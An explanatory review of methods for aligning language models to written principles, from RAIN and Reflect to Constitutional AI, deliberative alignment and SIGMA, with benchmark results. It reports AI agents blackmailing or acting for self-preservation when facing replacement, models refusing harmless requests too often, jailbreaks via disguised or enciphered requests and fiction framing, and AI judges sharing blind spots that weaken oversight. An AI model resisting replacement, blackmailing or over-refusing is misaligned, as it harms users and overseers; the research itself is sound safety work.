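RAIN gave partial protection against adversarial input. Li and colleagues used an automated method to find strings of text that made Vicuna, a family of tuned chat models, comply with harmful requests. RAIN cut the attack success rate from 86% to 72% on the 7B model and from 94% to 19% on the 33B model. The strings were designed to work against ordinary generation, though, and Li and colleagues don't claim that RAIN would withstand an attack designed for it, which could target the model's self-evaluation as well as its answer.

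### Reflect: checking a finished answer

RAIN needs access to the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial models often don't have. Reflect, a method from Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), works entirely through prompts:

1. The model answers the user with a list of principles, called a constitution, in its system prompt.
2. The same model rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle.
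3. If any rating is below 3, the model writes a critique and then a revised answer. Otherwise the user receives the first answer.

In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect a family. The first answer explains where people can legally buy firearms in the United States. The model scores this answer 2 on considering all perspectives, then writes a revised version that adds that views on gun ownership differ between communities. The critique comes before the revision so that the model can use it while rewriting.

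Bell and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral 7B Instruct, all already tuned. They compared each model using Reflect with the same model answering under the constitution without review. They drew 500 requests from each of two collections of difficult prompts and wrote a separate constitution for each collection. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. These are the violation rates, in per cent.

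| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF: constitution only | PKU-SafeRLHF: Reflect | HH-RLHF: constitution only | HH-RLHF: Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Reflect is most useful for catching rare failures. On the first collection, GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose only from 4.55 to 4.65, but its violations fell by more than half.

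However, many of these violations had little to do with harm. Bell and colleagues deliberately chose principles that the models had not been tuned to follow, such as "Avoid anthropocentrism" and "Include a historical parallel from a non-Western context". When the constitution contained only helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Reflect lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's violation rate from 0.27% to 0.20%. If that test also used 500 requests, this is a drop from four violations to three. Reflect helps a model follow unfamiliar rules, but this drop is too small to show that it makes a well-tuned model less harmful.

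With the plain constitution, Reflect used 3.7 times as many tokens as prompting with the constitution alone. With the unusual one, it used 5.0 times as many because it made more revisions. Bell and colleagues also adapted an older method, Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer. Under the unusual constitution, one cycle lowered the violation rate to 1.8%, compared with 3.5% for Reflect, but used 9.8 times as many tokens as the constitution alone. Under the plain constitution, it raised the rate to 0.6%. Rewriting a good answer can introduce new faults, so Reflect leaves highly rated answers unchanged.

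In another test, Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" in the constitution with "harmfulness". The answers became more combative, but their harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68, and the model still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. Reflect's results therefore depend partly on the model's earlier tuning. A successor, Reflect-Reasoning, adds its own training.

### ALIGN3: bringing in the rules at different points

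Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, so they can check a plan first. ALIGN3, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, inserts rules into that reasoning at three points. The model first reasons about behavioural rules, such as the content and format a task calls for. When it is about to stop reasoning, the program adds the safety rules and has the model revise its plan. Finally, the model checks the plan against all the rules and answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment instead trains a model to reason about safety rules.

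Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,500 requests in five settings, including children's stories, health education and computer code. Each setting has about ten safety rules and ten behavioural rules. Two thirds of the requests are unsafe, and the researchers disguised them to make the harmful intent harder to spot. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores 0. Any other answer scores 0.3 + 0.7b, where b is the share of the relevant behavioural rules that it follows. A safe answer that follows eight of ten behavioural rules scores 0.86, and a safe refusal that follows none scores 0.3. Scoring safety alone would reward models that refuse too often, such as Llama 3.2 1B, which gave more safe answers than Llama 3.3 70B but followed only 27% of the behavioural rules.

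These are the results for Qwen3-14B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model had all the rules in its prompt in every case.

| Method | Safe answers (%) | Behavioural rules followed (%) | Combined score (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 64.3 | 70.6 | 51.0 | 946 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 70.0 | 73.8 | 57.3 | 1,550 |
| Longer reasoning | 70.1 | 73.5 | 57.3 | 1,837 |
| ALIGN3 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 62.9 | 1,832 |

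The longer reasoning used as many tokens as ALIGN3 but brought no improvement, so ALIGN3's benefit must come from what the program adds to the reasoning and when it adds it. Rules at the top of a prompt may lose influence as the reasoning gets longer, and repeating the safety rules just before the answer would counteract that. On a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ALIGN3 raised the combined score from 35.0% to 42.8%.

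Even with ALIGN3, nearly a quarter of Qwen3-14B's answers broke at least one safety rule. Without the method, GPT-4.1 scored 69.2% and GPT-5-chat scored 82.1%, so using a better model still made more difference than improving the timing of the rules.

Zhang and colleagues also tried Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly revises its answer. It raised Qwen3-14B's combined score without reasoning from 51.0% to 58.0%, but lowered the weaker Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.5% to 35.2% while using 43 times as many tokens.

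### Does the ability depend on size and tuning?

Earlier research on bias had also found a difference between large and small models. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), after 50 to 1,000 steps of RLHF, and concluded that the ability to avoid harmful output on request emerges at 22 billion parameters.

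In one question from BBQ, one of the three tests, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Asking for an unbiased answer reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43%. The reduction was about 84% when the model wrote about how to avoid stereotypes before answering. That text is a self-generated prompt in the strict sense. Although the method is called "self-correction", the model never revised a draft in these tests.

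The BBQ benchmark is weak evidence for a threshold at 22 billion parameters, because smaller models showed almost no bias even without the instruction to avoid it and so had little to correct. A test of pronouns and occupations gives better evidence. Models of every size linked pronouns to the gender balance of occupations, but telling them not to do this weakened the link only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

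More RLHF reduced bias on BBQ but made no clear difference on the pronoun test. The third test asked whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and changed only the student's race. After 50 steps of RLHF, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend admitting Black students than white students, even when told to ignore race. After 1,000 steps, with the same instruction, it was 10 points more likely to recommend admitting Black students. The effect of a prompt can therefore depend heavily on how the model was tuned.

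Ganguli and colleagues did not test a model without RLHF, so their results can't show whether tuning is necessary. RAIN tested models that were only pretrained. Their accuracy in judging harm rose from 52% for LLaMA 7B to 84% for LLaMA 65B, and reached 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. A large enough model can apparently learn to recognise many kinds of harm from pretraining alone.

Good tuning may reduce the size a model needs to correct itself. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found that Phi-3, a safety-tuned Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, gave less biased answers when asked to. It beat Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters on the BBQ bias benchmark, while models with a billion parameters or fewer did not improve. The models came from different developers, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of size and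 training. An instruction to give biased answers also worked on the 7B and 70B Llama 2 models in every test, unlike the "harmfulness" principle in Reflect.

A model can also improve its answers without being able to tell that they are better. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B revise its text over several rounds and then choose the less toxic of two versions. The revisions reduced toxicity more often than the model identified the less toxic version. Feedback from a separate model worked better than instructions alone on all 12 tasks. On questions about age, for example, the share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with instructions and to 98.8% with outside feedback.

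Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They found that performance stabilizes over repeated rounds, and argue that the instructions activate moral concepts, which make the model less uncertain. Their results are compatible with the less optimistic findings if the instructions mainly steer the model towards more careful text. The improvement would then come from prompt steering and wouldn't require the model to find a mistake in its earlier answer.

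### Shared blind spots

If a model writes something harmful because it has learned too little about that kind of harm, it will probably also approve the answer. This problem affects all three methods, because the same weights are used to write and judge the answer.

How much self-review helps depends on why the model gives harmful answers. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are harmful. Six began with an unlucky choice of token, and the model catches 95% of these on review. The other four come from a gap in what it has learned, and it catches only 10% of those. One review leaves an average of 3.9 harmful answers, and a second leaves 3.3. If each review instead missed 39% of harmful answers at random, two reviews would leave an average of only 1.5.

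The success of RAIN on LLaMA 30B shows that many harmful answers are closer to slips, since the model that generated them could also reject them with the same weights. Human ratings of LLaMA-2 13B confirm that this kind of search can reduce harm. Judging is also a different task from writing, because the model can read the whole text and answer a direct question about it.

Other results support the objection. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) had models judge whether members of their own family had refused harmful requests. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 counted nearly all the replies as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not count. Bell and colleagues found that Reflect could work less well after they tuned a model on its revised answers. They suspect the tuned model had learned to mention the principles by name, which let poor answers pass its own review.

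Models fail to correct some errors in their own answers that they can correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same mistakes in mathematics and logic in either the user's message or the model's own reply. It defines a model's blind spot as the relative drop in its recovery rate when the mistake is in its own reply. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the problem to instruction tuning, because its sample answers rarely include a mistake followed by a correction.

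Similar problems occur in judgements about risk. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes and leaks of confidential documents. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

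These findings favour presenting the answer to the model in a separate question, as RAIN does. ALIGN3 has the model check a plan within the same chain of reasoning, which may make errors harder to notice. Tsui's results suggest that reasoning models can check their work this way in mathematics, but the results of Khullar and colleagues give less reason for confidence that they can do so for safety.

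However, a fresh look at an answer can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When a user presented these errors to the models, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The errors were in mathematics and factual answers, so the rate could differ when models judge harm.

Using a different model as the judge should help, but models share many blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared nine judge models on difficult exam questions. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they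 become more capable. This is a reason for caution about Reflect's results for GPT-4.1 Mini, because GPT-4.1 was the judge.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in safety judgements. Jev, a commercial safety judge, confidently approved 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Two other safety classifiers confidently missed 15 and 16 of those 30. If their errors had been independent, the first of these classifiers would have shared only about three misses with Jev. In a separate check, none of the language models tested, which included some of the most advanced, caught more than one of ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently approved. Some of these answers may be hard for any judge, but a second opinion wouldn't help in that case either.

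A judge that misses some harmful answers can still prevent many others. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using Jev's scores and a helpfulness score, and the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. In all 11 training runs with Jev's scores, the harmful answers that Jev confidently approved became rarer. In most runs, they declined more slowly than the ones it caught, so they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful answers.

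## Training a model on answers written under principles

Self-review with RAIN or Reflect multiplies the computation needed for every answer. A developer can instead have a model write careful answers once, following written instructions, and then train on those answers. The trained model needs neither the instructions nor the review. The simplest method of this kind trains the effect of a single prompt into the weights.

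### Prompt distillation

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) began by giving Anthropic's pretrained models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an AI assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt before they had built any tests. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour.

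But the prompt filled more than half of the models' context window. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would free that space, but it doesn't have the same effect as prompting. For example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common and doesn't start its next text with 64.

Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict text without the prompt as it had predicted it with the prompt. The loss is

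$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where C is the prompt, p₀ is the original model, and X is text from a large collection, such as the pretraining data. At each token, the original model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the new model's probabilities towards these. If the prompted model gives "Sorry" 90% and "Sure" 10%, the new model learns that split, not just whichever word a single sample happened to produce.

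If the loss reached zero on every text, the new model would respond to any input exactly as the prompted model does, so hostile input could undo its good behaviour just as easily. In the earlier example with two kinds of author, the prompt's effect would become part of the starting odds, which contrary text could still cancel. The advantage of training is that no one can remove this effect by deleting the prompt.

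The distilled models behaved much like the prompted ones. Distillation and prompting reduced toxic text by similar amounts, and both worked better in larger models when the opening text was toxic. Contractors who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a small loss from distillation. Anthropic later trained an RLHF assistant from distilled models, but dropped distillation in its work on Constitutional AI because reinforcement learning improved the models much more.

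### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces the fixed prompt with a process of criticism. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and started from a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. The supervised stage works like this:

1. The helpful model answers a request meant to provoke harm. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
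2. The program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model what is wrong with its answer. The model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer, now advising against the idea.
4. The program repeats the cycle until it has four revisions, drawing a principle each time.
5. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests and revised answers, without the principles or critiques.

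They used 182,831 such requests. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model wrote the rest. To keep the new model useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

Critiques improved the revisions of small models, but large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer without critiquing it first. Even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores. The principles seem to have worked mostly by prompting the model to use a general idea of harm it already had.

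The second stage is RLHF with a model instead of people judging harm. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. A feedback model, usually a pretrained one, then chooses between them according to a principle, such as preferring what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label. The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

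The confidence of the labels turned out to matter. If a label gives answer A a probability q of being better, the reward model's loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by

$$\log \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it was almost always nearly certain of its choice. Fitting a label of 98% requires a score gap of 3.9 between the two answers, and models trained on such labels gave extreme responses. Bai and colleagues limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the gap at about 0.4. Even with this limit, models trained for too long became harsh or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most provocations.

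Crowdworkers talked to two models at a time and chose the better reply. They found the model trained with the full Constitutional AI process more harmless than one trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. The model from the supervised stage alone was less harmless than the RLHF model. The comparison somewhat favours Constitutional AI because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer replies that explain an objection over replies that evade the question, while the human labels used to train the RLHF model came from an earlier period when workers had rewarded evasion.

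The method also relied on people more than its name suggests. People supplied all the helpfulness comparisons and thousands of the harmful requests, and the model that wrote the revisions had already been trained with RLHF.

### SELF-ALIGN: starting from a pretrained model

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used a pretrained model, LLaMA 65B, and no tuned model. They needed fewer than 300 lines of human writing: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 examples. InstructGPT had needed about 77,000 human annotations.

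The pretrained model first wrote new requests based on the seeds, including kinds it could not answer reliably, such as questions about future events. It then answered them with the principles and examples in its prompt. Each example includes "internal thoughts" before the reply. In one, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025, and the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and names the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge before responding. Sun and colleagues then removed the principles, examples and thoughts, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the requests and final answers alone. This freed more than 1,700 tokens in every conversation.

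The answers were too short, so they finally prompted the new model to write at length and trained on the results. They called the finished assistant Dromedary. The table gives its scores in per cent. The model picked the better of two answers for the first two columns and wrote its own answers for the others.

| Model | Picks the more harmless answer | Picks the better answer, all categories | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
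|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 71 | 77 | 57 | 53 |
| Dromedary before the last step | 91 | 85 | 74 | 57 |
| Dromedary | 91 | 83 | 72 | 61 |

ChatGPT scored 95% and 87% on the two choice tests. The rise from 71% to 91% is large, but the test measures whether the model can pick out a harmless answer, which is easier than writing one under pressure. GPT-4 judged Dromedary's answers better than those of OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 and worse than ChatGPT's. Dromedary's prompt for that test included two sample conversations.

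Sun and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than the pretrained model did when given the prompt used to produce the training data. They suggest that training on many good answers generalises to new questions. Dromedary still sometimes invented information, against its own principles. It is a weak assistant by present standards, and is now of interest mainly because its training required so little human writing and did not rely on a tuned model.

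### Deliberative alignment

Sun and colleagues deleted the model's reasoning about the rules before training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that keeps it. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. They put the relevant part of a written safety specification in the system prompt, and the model reasons about a request and answers it. A judge model that can read the specification filters the results.
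3. They delete the system prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the model learns what the rules say.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, and the judge model, still with access to the specification, supplies the reward.

In one published example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher and asks how to take payments that the police can't trace. OpenAI's o1 decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing without having it in context, identifies the cipher as an apparent attempt to get around that policy, and refuses.

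In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the principles only shape the training data, so the model has to infer the rules from thousands of examples. OpenAI argues that a model trained in this way may misjudge what the rules allow. It also criticises methods that work only at inference, such as Self-Refine, because they restrict the model to a fixed series of steps and don't teach it the specification.

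A developer could leave the specification in the prompt instead of training the model on it. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), a complete set of policies makes the context long and the answers slow, and the model may still overlook the rule that applies. OpenAI's main results compare o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and show that o1 was better both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They don't measure how much training improves on keeping the specification in the prompt. The other models also differed from o1 in much more than their safety training, including how long they reasoned before answering.

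### Unsafe answers that remain

Pathmanathan and Huang tested a common variant, in which a "student" model learns from the safety reasoning of a stronger "teacher". They used seven teachers and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers badly damaged students' general ability. Qwen2.5 14B lost about half of its performance after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

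The students also behaved inconsistently. When Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first received an unsafe answer received a safe one more than half the time. They also found that each student's next-token probabilities and final-token activations were closer to those of its original version on unsafe answers than on safe ones. The students seemed to fall back on their old behaviour sometimes, even while writing out the new style of reasoning.

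They used this to filter answers, generating eight and keeping the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. This reduced the success rate of adversarial requests by 28%, 31% and 35% on three benchmarks, while picking an answer at random made almost no difference. The filter still reduced the rate by 22%, 35% and 48% after a further round of reinforcement learning, so that round had not removed the old behaviour either.

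This fits the mixture theory, in which training makes an ill-behaved component rarer without deleting it. But part of the result has a simpler explanation. A refusal that discusses policy will look unlike the original model's writing wherever the unsafe answers come from, so a filter that selects for unfamiliar text will also select for refusals. The filter also reduced scores by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. Although Pathmanathan and Huang call the students' original versions "base" models, all six had already been through instruction tuning, so the unsafe behaviour may come from pretraining or from that earlier tuning.

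One response is to teach a model the specification more thoroughly before training it on any answers. Researchers at Anthropic did this with a specification about self-preservation that explains, for example, how fear of termination can undermine good judgement. They tested the models on Agentic Misalignment, in which an email agent about to be replaced can resort to blackmail or worse. Teaching the specification before fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning alone, modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively. Anthropic has also trained models on model-written documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

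### Training on labels without principles

Unsupervised elicitation does without the list of principles as well as the human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, explain the search for consistent labels that produced the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant mentioned earlier. A pretrained model labels a set of examples, such as whether an answer is true or which of two replies is better, and the search looks for the set of labels D with the best score. The main part of the score is

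$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big),$$

which measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the others. If 100 labels follow one idea that the model understands, and it predicts each with 90% confidence, the sum is about −11. If they are random and it can do no better than 50%, the sum is −69. Calling every answer correct would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score includes rules of logic, for example that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The search adds one label at a time and decides whether to keep it according to the change in the score. The developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

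With pretrained Llama 3 models, this method matched fine-tuning on correct labels at identifying common misconceptions, checking mathematics and judging helpfulness, and beat fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a reward model from Claude 3 Haiku, which they used to train an assistant from the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another Claude model judged this assistant better than one trained the same way with human labels.

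The tests covered truth and helpfulness, not refusals. The method can only find ideas that are already prominent in the model. If a developer preferred poems about the sun, the method could not find that preference, and its labels would be no better than chance. The same would apply to a company's particular policy on a topic such as medical advice. Wen and colleagues accept that developers still need something like a constitution to control what the model becomes.

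### SIGMA: a model that writes its own training tasks

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Johns Hopkins University gave Qwen3.6 27B a specification with chapters on safety, ethics and helpfulness, along with a short list of subject areas and possible threats. They left nearly everything else to the model. It was already a finished assistant that could reason, so the work tests whether a tuned model can improve itself.

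Qwen wrote 935 scenarios and developed them into 7,137 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one fact that changes the right response, such as whether someone has authorised an action. For each task, Qwen also wrote a checklist for marking answers. It then checked that the checklist agreed with the specification, that a good sample answer passed and a bad one failed, and that its own first attempt at one or both tasks fell short. It revised any pair that didn't meet these conditions.

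For the supervised version of SIGMA, Qwen answered each task 16 times with the specification in its prompt. The program kept the answer that did best on the checklist among those that Qwen judged to satisfy the whole specification, and trained on its reasoning and text without the specification. A separate version used reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{checklist}} \times R_{\text{spec}},$$

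where each factor is the share of items that Qwen marked as satisfied. An evasive answer that satisfies all eight sections of the specification but only one of five checklist items earns 0.2. One that meets four of the five items and six of the eight sections earns 0.6.

All the training tasks were single exchanges in a chat, but most of the safety tests put the model in other situations, including work as an agent with tools.

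| Test (per cent) | Qwen3.6 27B | SIGMA, supervised | SIGMA, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tool tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Harmless tool tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Unethical actions (Agentic Misalignment) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Pursuit of power or self-preservation (InstrumentalEval) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

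The drop from 79.1% to 3.8% is large for a model with no outside teacher. Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen generate its own data for deliberative alignment, using simpler prompts. The supervised version reduced unethical actions to 11.6%, so most of the gain came from training on reasoning about the specification, and the rest came from the better tasks. In the reinforcement learning version, leaving out the task checks and revisions raised the rate from 9.0% to 20.3%. Results improved much less on AgentHarm than on Agentic Misalignment. Zhang and colleagues also note that models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. A scenario with an email agent and a convenient secret may be easy to recognise.

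The content of the specification also matters. When it contained only the safety material, misalignment fell further, but the model carried out just 66.8% of the harmless tool tasks. Reducing the specification to its headings weakened the effect, so the explanations were useful.

The new behaviour depends heavily on reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the supervised model's reasoning, its rate of unethical actions rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. The original model's rate without reasoning was 84.0%, so training also improved how the model acts without reasoning. Still, a company that turns reasoning off to save money would lose much of the safety it had trained for.

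### What training adds to a prompt

All of these methods, like prompt steering, rely on what the model already understands. In a pilot experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen answered a sample of the simpler safety prompts with the specification in its prompt, and Qwen judged that every answer satisfied the specification. The model could already apply the document to those cases, and training taught it to do so without being shown the text. If a model misreads a principle, it will write bad answers under that principle, and training on them will make the misreading permanent.

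Training can produce a better model than prompting does, because developers can choose which answers to train on. Suppose a prompted model follows all its principles in 60% of its answers to a type of request. Prompt distillation aims to reproduce that rate. If the developer instead draws 16 answers and keeps the best, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.4¹⁶, or more than 99.999%. Even if the model succeeds only 5% of the time, the chance is 56%. SIGMA drops any request for which it finds no acceptable answer, so the training data can consist almost entirely of good answers, even to requests that the prompted model usually gets wrong. RAIN and the filter of Pathmanathan and Huang also choose among candidates, but they must repeat this for every user.

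This advantage depends on the judge. In SIGMA, the same model writes the tasks, checklists and answers and assigns the scores, so errors it misses when reviewing its own work can carry over into the training data. Correcting their effects may take another round of training, whereas a prompt would only need to be edited.

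## The same principles in the prompt and in the weights

Few of the comparisons so far isolate the effect of moving principles from the prompt into the weights, because the models usually differed in other ways too. A cleaner experiment would measure one model's behaviour with a set of principles in the prompt, then train the model on those principles and measure it again without them in the prompt. Several recent studies come close to this. Their results differ on which version behaves better, and much of the difference seems to come from how they did the training.

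### How Qwen3 writes and revises a guideline

Wang and colleagues used a method they call Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment (SGASA) on Qwen3. It starts from a small set of disguised requests, each labeled harmful or harmless.

1. The model writes more requests of the same kinds. It checks each new label several times, and the program keeps the requests whose label a majority of the checks confirm.
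2. From the original examples, the model writes a guideline. The instructions ask for rules based on the user's intent, the target and how usable the answer would be, and not on the wording of the examples.
3. The model applies the guideline to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, marking each decision as a refusal or an answer.
4. It reads up to eight harmful requests that it failed to refuse and up to eight harmless ones that it wrongly refused, then rewrites the whole guideline. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has four revisions.
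5. The program scores all five versions on another 200 requests and keeps the best.

The score of a guideline g is

$$q(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\text{harmful}} + A_{\text{harmless}}\big),$$

where R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and A is the share of harmless ones that it answers. Refusing everything scores 0.5, and so does refusing nothing, so a guideline can't win just by being strict.

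Revision helped, but later versions were not always better than earlier ones. On MaliciousEducator, a set of harmful requests presented as teaching material, revision raised the score of the 8B model's guideline from 0.867 to 0.967. Wang and colleagues tested three model sizes on two sets of requests, with GPT-4o as the main judge. In five of the six cases, the version the model selected was also the best on new requests, so the models could choose fairly well among their own guidelines without outside help.

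### The guideline in the prompt

The table gives the combined safety score described earlier, measured on WildJailbreak, the other set of disguised requests.

| Text in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.726 | 0.743 |
| Selected examples, as in URIAL | 0.771 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| Short safety reminder | 0.826 | 0.909 | 0.902 |
| OpenAI's usage policies | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.928 |
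| The model's own guideline | 0.776 | 0.960 | 0.943 |

Written rules worked better than examples for these tuned models, in keeping with GEPA's results.

For the two larger models, the self-written guideline performed best, although with the 14B model it beat OpenAI's policies by only 0.015. The guideline also had an advantage in this test because the model had written it from labelled examples of the same kinds of disguise, while OpenAI's policies are general rules for all users.

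The 4B model did better with either fixed text than with its own guideline, which allowed an ordinary answer if a prompt was "clearly fictional". People often disguise harmful requests as fiction. The 8B model's guideline called for a refusal "even in a fictional context", which may explain why the 4B model did so much better with that guideline (0.928) than with its own.

Larger models did not always write better guidelines. Averaged over the three models that used them, the 8B model's guideline scored 0.946 on WildJailbreak and the 14B model's scored 0.918. The 14B model's guideline made an exception for fiction with "critical reflection or ethical grounding", which a hostile user could easily claim. Larger models were better at using guidelines, with average scores rising from 0.865 for the 4B model to 0.916 for the 14B model. GPT-4o also rated the guidelines on whether they focused on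 content, closed loopholes about framing and drew a consistent line. These ratings correlated with the scores on WildJailbreak (r = 0.78) and MaliciousEducator (r = 0.94).

### After training, without the guideline

To move the guideline into the weights, Wang and colleagues had the 8B and 14B models answer requests with the guideline in the prompt. They used a rule-based check to keep only refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. They then trained each model on 200 examples of each kind, with the guideline removed from the prompts.

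| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untreated | 0.486 | 0.967 | 0.726 |
| 8B, guideline in the prompt | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.960 |
| 8B, trained, no guideline | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| 14B, untreated | 0.524 | 0.962 | 0.743 |
| 14B, guideline in the prompt | 0.924 | 0.962 | 0.943 |
| 14B, trained, no guideline | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.876 |

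Training raised the combined score by 0.141 for the 8B model and 0.133 for the 14B model, or 60% and 67% of the gain from putting the guideline in the prompt. The trained 14B model handled harmful requests slightly more safely than the prompted one, and it scored lower overall only because it refused too many harmless requests. For the 8B model, over-refusal accounts for about 70% of the shortfall. Training made both models cautious enough, but they distinguished harmful from harmless requests less precisely than they did with the guideline in the prompt.

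With more training examples, the 8B model's score for handling harmful requests safely rose from 0.629 to 0.981, but its score for answering harmless ones fell sharply after 150 to 200 examples of each kind. A further round of preference training raised each model's score on harmless requests by only 0.010.

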